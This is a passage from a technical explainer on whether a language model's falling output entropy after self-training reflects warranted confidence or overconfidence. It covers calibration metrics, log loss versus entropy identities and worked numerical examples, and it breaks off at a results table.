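# Telling warranted confidence from overconfidence when self-training lowers a language model's output entropy

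## Self-training, output entropy and calibration

Self-training means training a language model on text it generated itself. Developers use it because human-written solutions are expensive, while a model can generate thousands of its own. Self-training usually makes the model's outputs less varied. When asked the same question twenty times, the model gives the same answer more often than before, and it assigns that answer a higher probability.

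Suppose a developer runs two saved versions of a model, one from before self-training and one from after, on the same test questions. In this invented example, the earlier version answers 60% correctly and gives its answers an average probability of 62%. The later version answers 65% correctly and gives its answers an average probability of 85%. The later version is better at the task, but most of its added confidence is unwarranted, because accuracy rose by only five percentage points while average probability rose by twenty-three. If accuracy had risen to 83%, the added confidence would have been warranted. To judge a real pair of versions, the developer has to check whether accuracy has risen about as much as confidence.

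### The self-training loop

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the token probabilities along it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

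Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written.

Each round of self-training begins with sampling: the model writes one or more responses to every question in a pool. The developer sets the conditions, usually a temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, and often a truncation rule, which bars the least likely tokens. Next comes selection, where some rule decides which responses to keep. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the kept responses, most often by minimising the cross-entropy loss

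$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{kept}} \ \sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which falls as the model gives more probability to the kept text. The updated model then answers the questions afresh, and a new round starts.

Self-training methods differ in which weights each new round starts from. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) runs five rounds, each starting from the latest weights, so the changes compound. To avoid overfitting, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) returns to the original pretrained model each round and fine-tunes it on the newest data.

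The loss above has no term for whether a response is correct. Correctness can affect training only through the choice of which responses to keep, and most of the main forms of self-training differ in that choice.

Unfiltered self-training trains a model on all, or almost all, of its own outputs. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They remove empty responses and one-line stubs, then fine-tune on the rest without testing the code. The loop that Sumit and colleagues study is also unfiltered, but uses trivia questions.

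Where an answer key exists, the developer can keep only the correct responses. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) has the model write out its reasoning and an answer, and keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the key. For a question the model gets wrong, the developer supplies the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and then deletes the hint from the training example, as though the model had found the solution unaided. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use a simpler version called rejection sampling. They draw up to 100 solutions per problem, discard those with wrong answers or faulty calculations, and keep one solution for each distinct list of equations, so that near-copies of the same method do not fill the training set. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, call this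 kind of training a "positive-only" loop. They argue that because the model never trains on a failed attempt marked as a failure, it gets no practice in telling sound reasoning from unsound.

Without an answer key, the model's own votes can stand in for one. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sample $m = 32$ responses per question, read off the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and take the most common:

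$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Every response that ends in $\tilde{a}$ goes into the training set, whether or not $\tilde{a}$ is true. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded responses more probable. A response earns 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 if it does not.

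*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. A small sample may miss the answer the model actually favours, which drawing more responses fixes. Or the model may favour a wrong answer, in which case more responses only confirm the error, and in general nobody can detect it without external labels. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) proposes a related method, in which the model checks its own solutions instead of taking a vote, and warns that training on self-generated data can leave a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

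On-policy self-distillation dispenses with selection and uses a better-informed copy of the model as a teacher. In the version that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution $y^*$ and the student's prompt contains only the question. The student writes a response $\hat{y}$. The teacher writes nothing; the developer runs it over the student's text to obtain the probabilities it would have given at each token, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards those:

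$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n} D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n})\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\big)\right]$$

$D$ measures how far apart the teacher's and student's distributions are, and training changes only the student's. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare the teacher to someone taking an open-book exam and the student to someone taking a closed-book one. The teacher can be certain because it has seen the solution. If the response ends with a stated confidence, the teacher's figure will be close to 100%, and the student learns to reproduce that figure without having seen the solution.

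### Entropy and its levels

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when all $k$ outcomes are equally likely. Two answers at 50% each give 0.69 nats; at 90% and 10% they give 0.33.

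For a language model the figure depends on what counts as an outcome. Token entropy takes the distribution over the next token at one position, and researchers usually report its average over many positions. Response entropy takes whole responses as the outcomes:

$$H_{\text{resp}}(x) = -\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x) \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A language model's output entropy is a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to list. This sum equals the expected total of the token entropies along a response drawn from the model, so we can estimate it from a modest number of samples. Truncated sampling would bias the estimate because the responses would come from a different distribution.

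Answer entropy first merges responses that give the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do the merging with a function $B$ that maps each response to an answer class; in practice they prompt a strong language model to extract a short answer. A class then has the combined probability of all its wordings:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, B(x,y)=a} p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad H_{\text{ans}}(x) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x) \ln \pi(a \mid x)$$

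In their example, a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it splits its probability equally among the three, its response entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, but its answer entropy is zero because all three give the same answer. A report that entropy fell is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which entropy was measured.

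### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the number that a reader or program takes as the model's probability that its answer is right. It may come from the probability on a multiple-choice letter, the share of samples that agree, a yes-or-no self-check, or a percentage the model writes out. These measures can differ for the same answer.

Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ for the true answer and $\hat{p}_i$ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

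$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration can only be measured over a set of questions, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It also depends on which questions are in the set. A model may be calibrated on trivia and badly overconfident on algebra, so a comparison of a model before and after self-training should use the same questions both times. Confidence and accuracy must also refer to the same answer. If confidence is the probability of the model's most likely answer, accuracy has to be the share of questions on which that answer is right.

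No finite test has enough answers at exactly 70% to check the definition directly, so evaluators group answers into $M$ bins by confidence. Let $r_i$ equal 1 when $\hat{y}_i$ matches $y_i$ and 0 when it does not. For bin $B_m$, containing $|B_m|$ answers,

$$\text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} r_i}{|B_m|}, \qquad \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} \hat{p}_i}{|B_m|}$$

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Points on the diagonal show calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. A large departure from the diagonal may therefore be based on only a few answers.

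Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The absolute value discards direction, so ECE cannot distinguish a model that is too sure from one that is too hesitant. The overconfidence gap, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues report alongside ECE, keeps the sign:

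$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Calculating it requires no bins. If it is split by bin, it is a weighted average of the differences between confidence and accuracy, while ECE averages their absolute values. Overconfidence in one bin can therefore cancel underconfidence in another, so the size of the gap never exceeds ECE. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction.

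### A ten-question example

In an example with ten answers and bins of width 0.1, only three of the ten bins contain any answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of calibration in self-improving models, uses the same bin width.

| Bin | Confidence of each answer | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.52, 0.58 | 2 of 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
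| 0.7–0.8 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.78 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 3 of 4 | 0.96 | 0.75 | +0.21 |

The bins hold 20%, 40% and 40% of the answers, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.21 = 0.274$$

The ten confidences add up to 7.94 and seven answers are right, so

$$\text{Gap} = 0.794 - 0.700 = +0.094$$

The model is overconfident by about nine points overall, but its confidence is off by about 27 points in a typical bin. The figures differ because of the two hesitant answers that were right. In the overall gap, their underconfidence offsets part of the overconfidence elsewhere, but in ECE it adds to the error.

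If one of those two hesitant answers had been wrong, accuracy would drop to 60% and the gap would grow to 0.194, but ECE would fall to 0.194 because the lowest bin would be almost calibrated. A lower ECE after training therefore doesn't prove that the model is better, and on a set this small, a single answer can change the gap or ECE a lot.

A model can also be well calibrated even if its confidences don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model had given all ten of the original answers a confidence of 0.70, both ECE and the gap would be zero, but the three wrong answers would look as reliable as the other seven. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is a separate property called discrimination, which AUROC measures. The overall level of confidence, by contrast, can be shifted by changing a single rescaling number, the temperature.

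### Who relies on the number

Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its vision network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle ahead, and of a diagnostic system that should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Programs apply similar rules to language models' answers. A program might accept every answer with confidence above 0.9 and send the rest to a person. This rule accepts four of the ten answers in the table. Their mean confidence of 0.96 implies an error rate of 4%, but one of the four is wrong. If self-training then raises the confidence of more answers above 0.9 without making them more accurate, the same rule sends fewer answers to a person and lets more mistakes through.

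Majority-vote training is another such program. The model's most frequent sampled answer becomes the next round's training target, so when the model strongly favours a wrong answer, it is trained on that answer.

An accuracy benchmark does not detect any of this, because it records only whether each answer is right. If the confidence of the three wrong answers in the table rose to 0.99, the score would still be 70%. Sumit and colleagues likewise argue that a self-trained model has deteriorated if its accuracy holds steady while it grows more certain of its wrong answers, and that accuracy scores will not reveal this.

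## Why lower entropy does not by itself show overconfidence

A drop in output entropy after self-training does not by itself show that a model has become overconfident. Sometimes it has, but a model that learns to answer more questions correctly should also give less varied answers.

### What the inference assumes

To get from "entropy fell" to "the model is now overconfident", the developer needs four further assumptions:

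1. The entropy that fell is answer entropy.
2. The confidence comes from the same distribution over answers as the entropy.
3. The model was calibrated before self-training.
4. The model's log loss on held-out questions fell by less than its entropy did.

Held-out questions are ones that played no part in training. Log loss is the penalty a model incurs for giving the correct answer a low probability. If $a_i^*$ is the correct answer to question $x_i$, and $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers, then

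$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \pi(a_i^* \mid x_i)$$

It is zero if the model always gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Token or response entropy can fall because the model has settled on one wording, without any fall in answer entropy. Even if answer entropy has fallen, confidence may not have risen if the developer measures it by the percentage the model writes out, because the sampled answers may agree more often while the model still writes "70%". The same problem can arise if the developer samples at one temperature to measure entropy and at another to measure confidence, because each temperature produces a different distribution.

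### Entropy and log loss in a calibrated model

The assumptions about earlier calibration and log loss rest on an identity. We rank the model's possible answers to each question from most to least probable and write their probabilities as $c = (c_1, c_2, \dots)$. Ordinary calibration concerns only the answer the model gives, while full calibration requires that, for every $k$, the $k$-th answer is correct on a fraction $c_k$ of all the questions for which the model produces the probabilities $c$.

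Now take all the questions that share one such list. On a fraction $c_k$ of them the $k$-th answer is correct, and the model's log loss there is $-\ln c_k$. The average log loss over these questions is

$$\sum_k c_k \,(-\ln c_k) = H(c)$$

which is the entropy of the list. The top answer is right on a fraction $c_1$ of the same questions, and $c_1$ is also the probability the model gives it. Averaging over all lists gives

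$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \mathbb{E}[H_{\text{ans}}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[c_1] = \text{accuracy of the top answer}$$

*Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (2023) builds a calibration measure for single predictions on the equality between log loss and entropy.

Suppose a model is fully calibrated both before and after training, and training lowers its log loss on held-out questions. Its entropy must then have fallen by the same amount. If its entropy had not changed, the model would now be miscalibrated.

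Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in its top answer exactly when no rule that raises or lowers that answer's probability according to its current value can reduce the log loss. For example, if a model gives its top answer 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them, lowering that probability across the group would reduce the loss.

To apply the identity to a model before and after self-training, write $H_0$ and $L_0$ for its earlier entropy and log loss, and $H_1$ and $L_1$ for the later ones. Rearranging the terms gives

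$$L_1 - H_1 = (L_0 - H_0) + \big[(H_0 - H_1) - (L_0 - L_1)\big]$$

Log loss minus entropy after self-training equals the same difference before it, plus the amount by which entropy fell further than log loss. If the model was fully calibrated before, that difference started at zero, so a larger fall in entropy leaves entropy below log loss, and the model is no longer fully calibrated. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a model that started with too much entropy, because its entropy can fall further than its log loss without ending up below it.

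### Two examples with two possible answers

When a question has only two possible answers, the probability $p$ of the top answer determines the entropy, written $h(p)$ here.

A hypothetical model gives its top answer a probability of 60% on every question and is right 60% of the time. Self-training then raises its accuracy to 80%. The table compares three confidence levels it might have afterward.

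| | Confidence | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| After, confidence unchanged | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.673 | 0.592 | −0.20 |
| After, confidence matches accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| After, confidence overshoots | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.199 | 0.640 | +0.15 |

To stay calibrated, the model's entropy has to fall by 0.173 nats. If its entropy does not change, the model ends up underconfident by 20 points. In other cases, calibration can shift toward overconfidence while entropy stays flat. If confidence overshoots, entropy falls by 0.474 nats, and log loss still improves by 0.033 nats. A developer who saw only that entropy had fallen could not tell the calibrated outcome from the overconfident one.

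The model in the table is equally confident on every question, but the conclusion also holds when confidence varies. A calibrated two-answer model with 60% accuracy has an entropy of at least 0.555 nats, the value when it is certain on a fifth of the questions and undecided on the rest. At 80% accuracy, its entropy is at most 0.500 nats, so a calibrated model that improves from 60% to 80% must lose entropy. For smaller gains, the ranges can overlap. At 65% accuracy, a calibrated model can have anywhere from 0.485 to 0.647 nats, so a gain of five points need not lower entropy. Accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how much entropy a calibrated model should lose, while log loss gives the exact amount.

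Entropy can also fall, with calibration intact, when accuracy does not change at all. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and gives its top answer 0.7 every time. After training it is still right on 70%, but it now gives 0.9 on half the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 on the other half, where it is right half the time. Its entropy has gone from 0.611 nats to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(0.5) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.325) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.693) = 0.509$$

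Calibration is perfect and mean confidence is 0.7 both before and after. The model has become better at separating questions it can answer from questions on which it is guessing, and this improvement also lowers its log loss from 0.611 to 0.509. A developer who inferred overconfidence from the lower entropy and flat accuracy would be wrong.

### What a comparison of log loss and entropy can miss

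Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, turn the comparison into a signed score, log loss minus entropy. A positive score indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. With two possible answers the score simplifies to

$$L - H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - r_i)\,\ln\frac{\hat{p}_i}{1-\hat{p}_i}$$

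with $\hat{p}_i$ and $r_i$ again standing for the confidence and correctness of an answer, here the top one. Without the logarithm, this would be the overconfidence gap. The logarithm weights each answer by its log-odds, which are zero at 50% confidence and grow without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

As Sumler and colleagues point out, a forecast of 50% therefore scores zero whichever answer is correct. Errors at different confidence levels can also cancel. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and is right on 80% of those, and gives 0.75 on the other half and is right on 95% of those. The log-odds at 0.9 are exactly twice those at 0.75, so ten percentage points of overconfidence in the first half offset twenty points of underconfidence in the second. Entropy and log loss are both 0.444 nats, yet the model's ECE is 0.15 and it is less accurate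 on the questions where it is more confident.

Because of the weighting, the score and the overconfidence gap can also have opposite signs. If the model were right on 90% instead of 95% of the questions where its confidence is 0.75, its log loss would rise to 0.471 nats and the score would indicate overconfidence. Its mean confidence would be 0.825 and its accuracy 0.85, so the gap would still be slightly negative. Sumler and colleagues want overconfidence to count for more because they regard a confident mistake as more dangerous than hesitation. The score for a single answer has a minimum of about −0.28 but no maximum, so a few very confident mistakes can outweigh a lot of hesitation.

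With three or more possible answers, entropy may be too low even when confidence in the top answer is right. Suppose a model always gives its three leading answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they are correct 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but entropy is 0.898 nats and log loss is 1.118 nats because the probabilities for the second and third answers are swapped. Entropy below log loss therefore shows that full calibration has failed somewhere, but a developer who cares only about the top answer still has to check its calibration separately.

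If the developer estimates answer probabilities from 32 samples and the correct answer never appears, its estimated probability is zero and the log loss is infinite, so the developer has to set a small minimum probability. Entropy computed from sample shares also tends to be too low because rare answers are missing, so a calibrated model's entropy can appear lower than its log loss. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the developer can read the probability of every option directly.

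### Sharpness subject to calibration

Statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate a weather forecaster whose forecasts have become more definite. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the sharper of two calibrated forecasts. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes.

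Answer entropy measures sharpness in this sense, and lower entropy means a sharper forecast. Because a developer can estimate entropy without an answer key, entropy alone cannot show overconfidence.

Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the principle with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and forecasts the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

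| | Ideal | Climatological |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of the 50% interval | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| Average log loss | 1.41 | 1.75 |

The two forecasters are equally well calibrated by the interval test, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are about 30% narrower. The identity holds here too, since the entropy is 1.42 nats for the ideal forecaster's distribution and 1.77 nats for the climatological forecaster's, close to the log losses in the table. If the climatological forecaster learned to use $\mu$, its forecasts would lose about 0.35 nats of entropy without becoming overconfident.

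The same simulation includes a forecaster, adapted from an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One centers the distribution half a unit too high, another centers it half a unit too low, and the third centers it correctly but makes it too wide. Every forecast is faulty, yet 50.9% of outcomes fall inside the 50% intervals and 89.5% inside the 90% intervals. As with entropy and log loss, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall test.

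### Whether the model was calibrated to begin with

Self-training often starts from a model that is not calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been pretrained on text, were almost always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true of both weak and strong models, and calibration error in these cases did not correlate with accuracy.

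When the same base models reasoned step by step about mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Developers often self-train models on step-by-step mathematics solutions, so some will start with an underconfident model, whose entropy can fall somewhat without making it overconfident.

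Suppose, as an invented example, that a model choosing between two answers gives its top answer a probability of 0.75 and is right 95% of the time. Self-training then raises that probability to 0.95 without changing any top answer. Entropy falls from 0.562 to 0.199 nats, a drop of 0.364, while log loss falls from 0.343 to 0.199, a drop of 0.144. Entropy falls more than twice as far as log loss, even though the model went from being underconfident by 20 points to being calibrated.

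A model may also be overconfident before self-training begins. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in many models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between pairs of responses. If self-training lowers an overconfident model's entropy and log loss by equal amounts, its entropy is still too low by as much as before. Comparing only the changes would not reveal this, so the developer also needs to compare the levels of entropy and log loss.

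### Entropy calibration of whole responses

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison for whole passages of text in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They tested whether a model's entropy per word, measured on text it generates, matches its log loss per word on real text. They report both as exponentials, which can be read as the number of plausible choices for the next word. For OpenAI's GPT-2, the log loss corresponded to 23.7 choices and the entropy of its generated text to 61.2. The other three models they tested also had too much entropy.

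Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of every complete sequence to the same power, then rescaling the results to sum to one, can remove the mismatch without increasing log loss. The slope of the log loss with respect to the power is proportional to the difference between the average log probability of real text and that of generated text. At the power that minimises log loss, the slope is zero, so entropy and log loss agree. Nobody can compute this adjustment exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible sequences. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, approximate it by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how much entropy would probably follow it. In their experiments, this produced more diverse text and better mathematical reasoning than the usual truncation rules.

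Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its log loss on human text. They derive the definition from ordinary calibration, with entropy replacing confidence and log loss replacing the error rate. A strict version would require the two to match at every level of entropy. They study a version that requires a match only on average, which they note is weaker. It allows the cancellation described above.

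The experiments covered four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems. Entropy was well above log loss, and the difference grew as the generated text became longer, probably because a model occasionally produces an odd token and has to continue from it, which makes the text that follows less predictable. Larger models were hardly better than small ones on articles and stories, but they were better on code. These results are compatible with good calibration on short answers, because a short answer ends before such errors can build up.

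Instruction tuning generally lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Lowering the sampling temperature also reduced entropy and raised log loss. Llama 3 was an exception because instruction tuning appeared to increase its calibration error, although Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with how their code tokenized its text.

Some loss of response entropy therefore corrects an excess in a base model that writes long responses. The findings about instruction-tuned models are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they may seem, because Cao and colleagues measure log loss on human writing. A model that has adopted its own style of reply has a higher loss on that writing even if the facts in its replies are right. To judge a model's confidence in its answers, a developer should first group the responses by answer, then compare answer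 entropy with log loss on the correct answers.

### A low-entropy model with low calibration error

In one published comparison, the model with the lowest entropy also had the lowest ECE, though none of the models was self-trained. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on human-supplied labels to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Steele either updated all of the model's weights or used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The rank of those matrices limits how much the model can change.

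| Training method | Entropy (nats) | Mean confidence | ECE | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.667 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.149 | 0.607 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.152 | 0.541 |

The model with all weights updated had about a fifth of the entropy and about an eighth of the ECE of the rank-4 LoRA model. Its ECE was also lower on sentence pairs that human annotators disagreed about (0.045 against 0.289). Judging overconfidence by entropy alone would have flagged the model with the smallest calibration error.

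The figures come from a single training run for each method, and the calibration measurements were probably made on training examples, which Steele tracked throughout each run, not on the validation questions. The fully trained model had a confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018. Because the overconfidence gap never exceeds ECE, its accuracy on the measured questions was at least 94%, but its validation accuracy was 66.7%. The LoRA figures do not fit the validation accuracies either. If the fully trained model was about as confident on the validation questions, it was overconfident there by nearly 30 points.

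Checking a self-trained model on its own training questions can mislead a developer in the same way, particularly if training kept only the responses that matched an answer key. The model has then been trained on correct responses to those questions, so its accuracy on them may be far higher than on new ones.

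## Why higher accuracy does not by itself justify the added confidence

Whether higher accuracy after self-training justifies a model's extra confidence depends on which kind of accuracy rose. Benchmark scores are often sampled accuracy, the share of single random samples that are right. A model can improve this score just by giving more probability to the answer that was already most likely on each question, and its confidence then rises much more than its accuracy.

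### Sharpening a calibrated model

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, and is calibrated, so the top answer is right on 70% of questions. A random sample is right if the model draws its top answer and that answer is right, or if it draws the other answer and that one is right. Sampled accuracy is therefore

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

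Suppose training squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The top answer's probability becomes $0.49/(0.49+0.09) = 0.845$. The two answers keep their order, so the top answer is still right on 70% of questions, but sampled accuracy rises to $0.7 \times 0.845 + 0.3 \times 0.155 = 0.638$. Higher exponents raise both the top answer's probability and sampled accuracy further.

| Exponent | Confidence in top answer | Accuracy of top answer | Sampled accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
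|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before) | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.638 | +0.145 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.70 | 0.687 | +0.267 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.700 | +0.300 |

A benchmark would show a gain of twelve points, although the model ranks the right answer first on no more questions than before. The model still ends up overconfident if we measure confidence by the probability of the sampled answer instead of the top answer. The mean of that probability starts at 0.58, equal to sampled accuracy, and ends at 1, so the final gap between confidence and accuracy is again 0.30. The overconfidence does show up in log loss: squaring the probabilities raises it from 0.611 to 0.677 nats while entropy falls.

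The general result needs only the definition of calibration. Write $c_1(x) \ge c_2(x) \ge \dots$ for the model's answer probabilities on question $x$. Sharpening with exponent $\alpha > 1$ replaces them with

$$q_k(x) = \frac{c_k(x)^\alpha}{\sum_j c_j(x)^\alpha}$$

The order of the answers stays the same, and so does the accuracy $A$ of the top answer. As $\alpha$ grows, $q_1(x)$ approaches 1 on every question without a tie for first place, and the overconfidence gap approaches $1 - A$. If the model began calibrated in its top answer, $A$ equals the mean of $c_1$, so

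$$\text{Gap}_{\text{final}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[c_1(x)]$$

Full sharpening makes a calibrated model more overconfident on questions where it was less sure. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half also ends with a gap of 0.30 between average confidence and accuracy, but 0.275 of that comes from the questions where it gave 0.45.

Sampled accuracy cannot rise as much as confidence. In a fully calibrated model, where lower-ranked answers are also right as often as their probabilities imply, sampled accuracy starts at $\mathbb{E}[\sum_k c_k^2]$ and ends at $\mathbb{E}[c_1]$. Among questions with the same list of probabilities, the gain is

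$$c_1 - \sum_k c_k^2 \;\le\; c_1(1 - c_1)$$

while confidence gains $1 - c_1$. Since $c_1(1-c_1)$ is never more than a quarter, full sharpening of such a model can add at most 25 percentage points of sampled accuracy. That can still look impressive. If a calibrated model gives one answer 0.40 and twelve others 0.05 each, sharpening raises its sampled accuracy from 19% to 40% and leaves it overconfident by 60 points.

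Researchers call the sharpened distribution a power distribution, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it to connect several ways of improving a model without outside feedback. These methods usually raise the probabilities of whole responses, rather than answers, to a power. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws approximately from a base model's power distribution without changing the model's weights. The single responses it produced for reasoning problems were about as accurate as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. Since the weights were the same, the improvement cannot have come from new knowledge.

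Training can build the same sharpening into the weights. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the model learned an exponent between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on a setting in the training loss, so real training can sharpen as much as squaring does. The usual self-training recipes sharpen the model, but Sumit and colleagues kept entropy flat by training once on untruncated samples.

### Comparing sampled accuracy with majority-vote accuracy

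The derivation suggests comparing sampled accuracy and majority-vote accuracy before and after self-training. On held-out questions, the developer draws many responses from each version of the model under the same sampling settings and computes both measures. If only sampled accuracy has risen, the model has concentrated its probability on the answers it already gave most often. If majority-vote accuracy has also risen, the model has gained new accuracy, because its most common answer is now right on more questions.

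If a model was calibrated before training, its mean confidence in the top answer should rise by as much as its majority-vote accuracy does. If vote accuracy goes from 70% to 74% while mean confidence goes from 70% to 90%, the accuracy gain justifies four of the 20 percentage points of added confidence.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports the relevant figures for Qwen3-8B on 5,000 chemical reactions. The table compares the first and last of three training stages.

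| | First stage | Last stage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample right | 28.7% | 41.6% | 12.9 |
| Most common of nine answers right | 46.1% | 54.0% | 7.9 |
| At least one of nine answers right | 63.8% | 67.9% | 4.1 |

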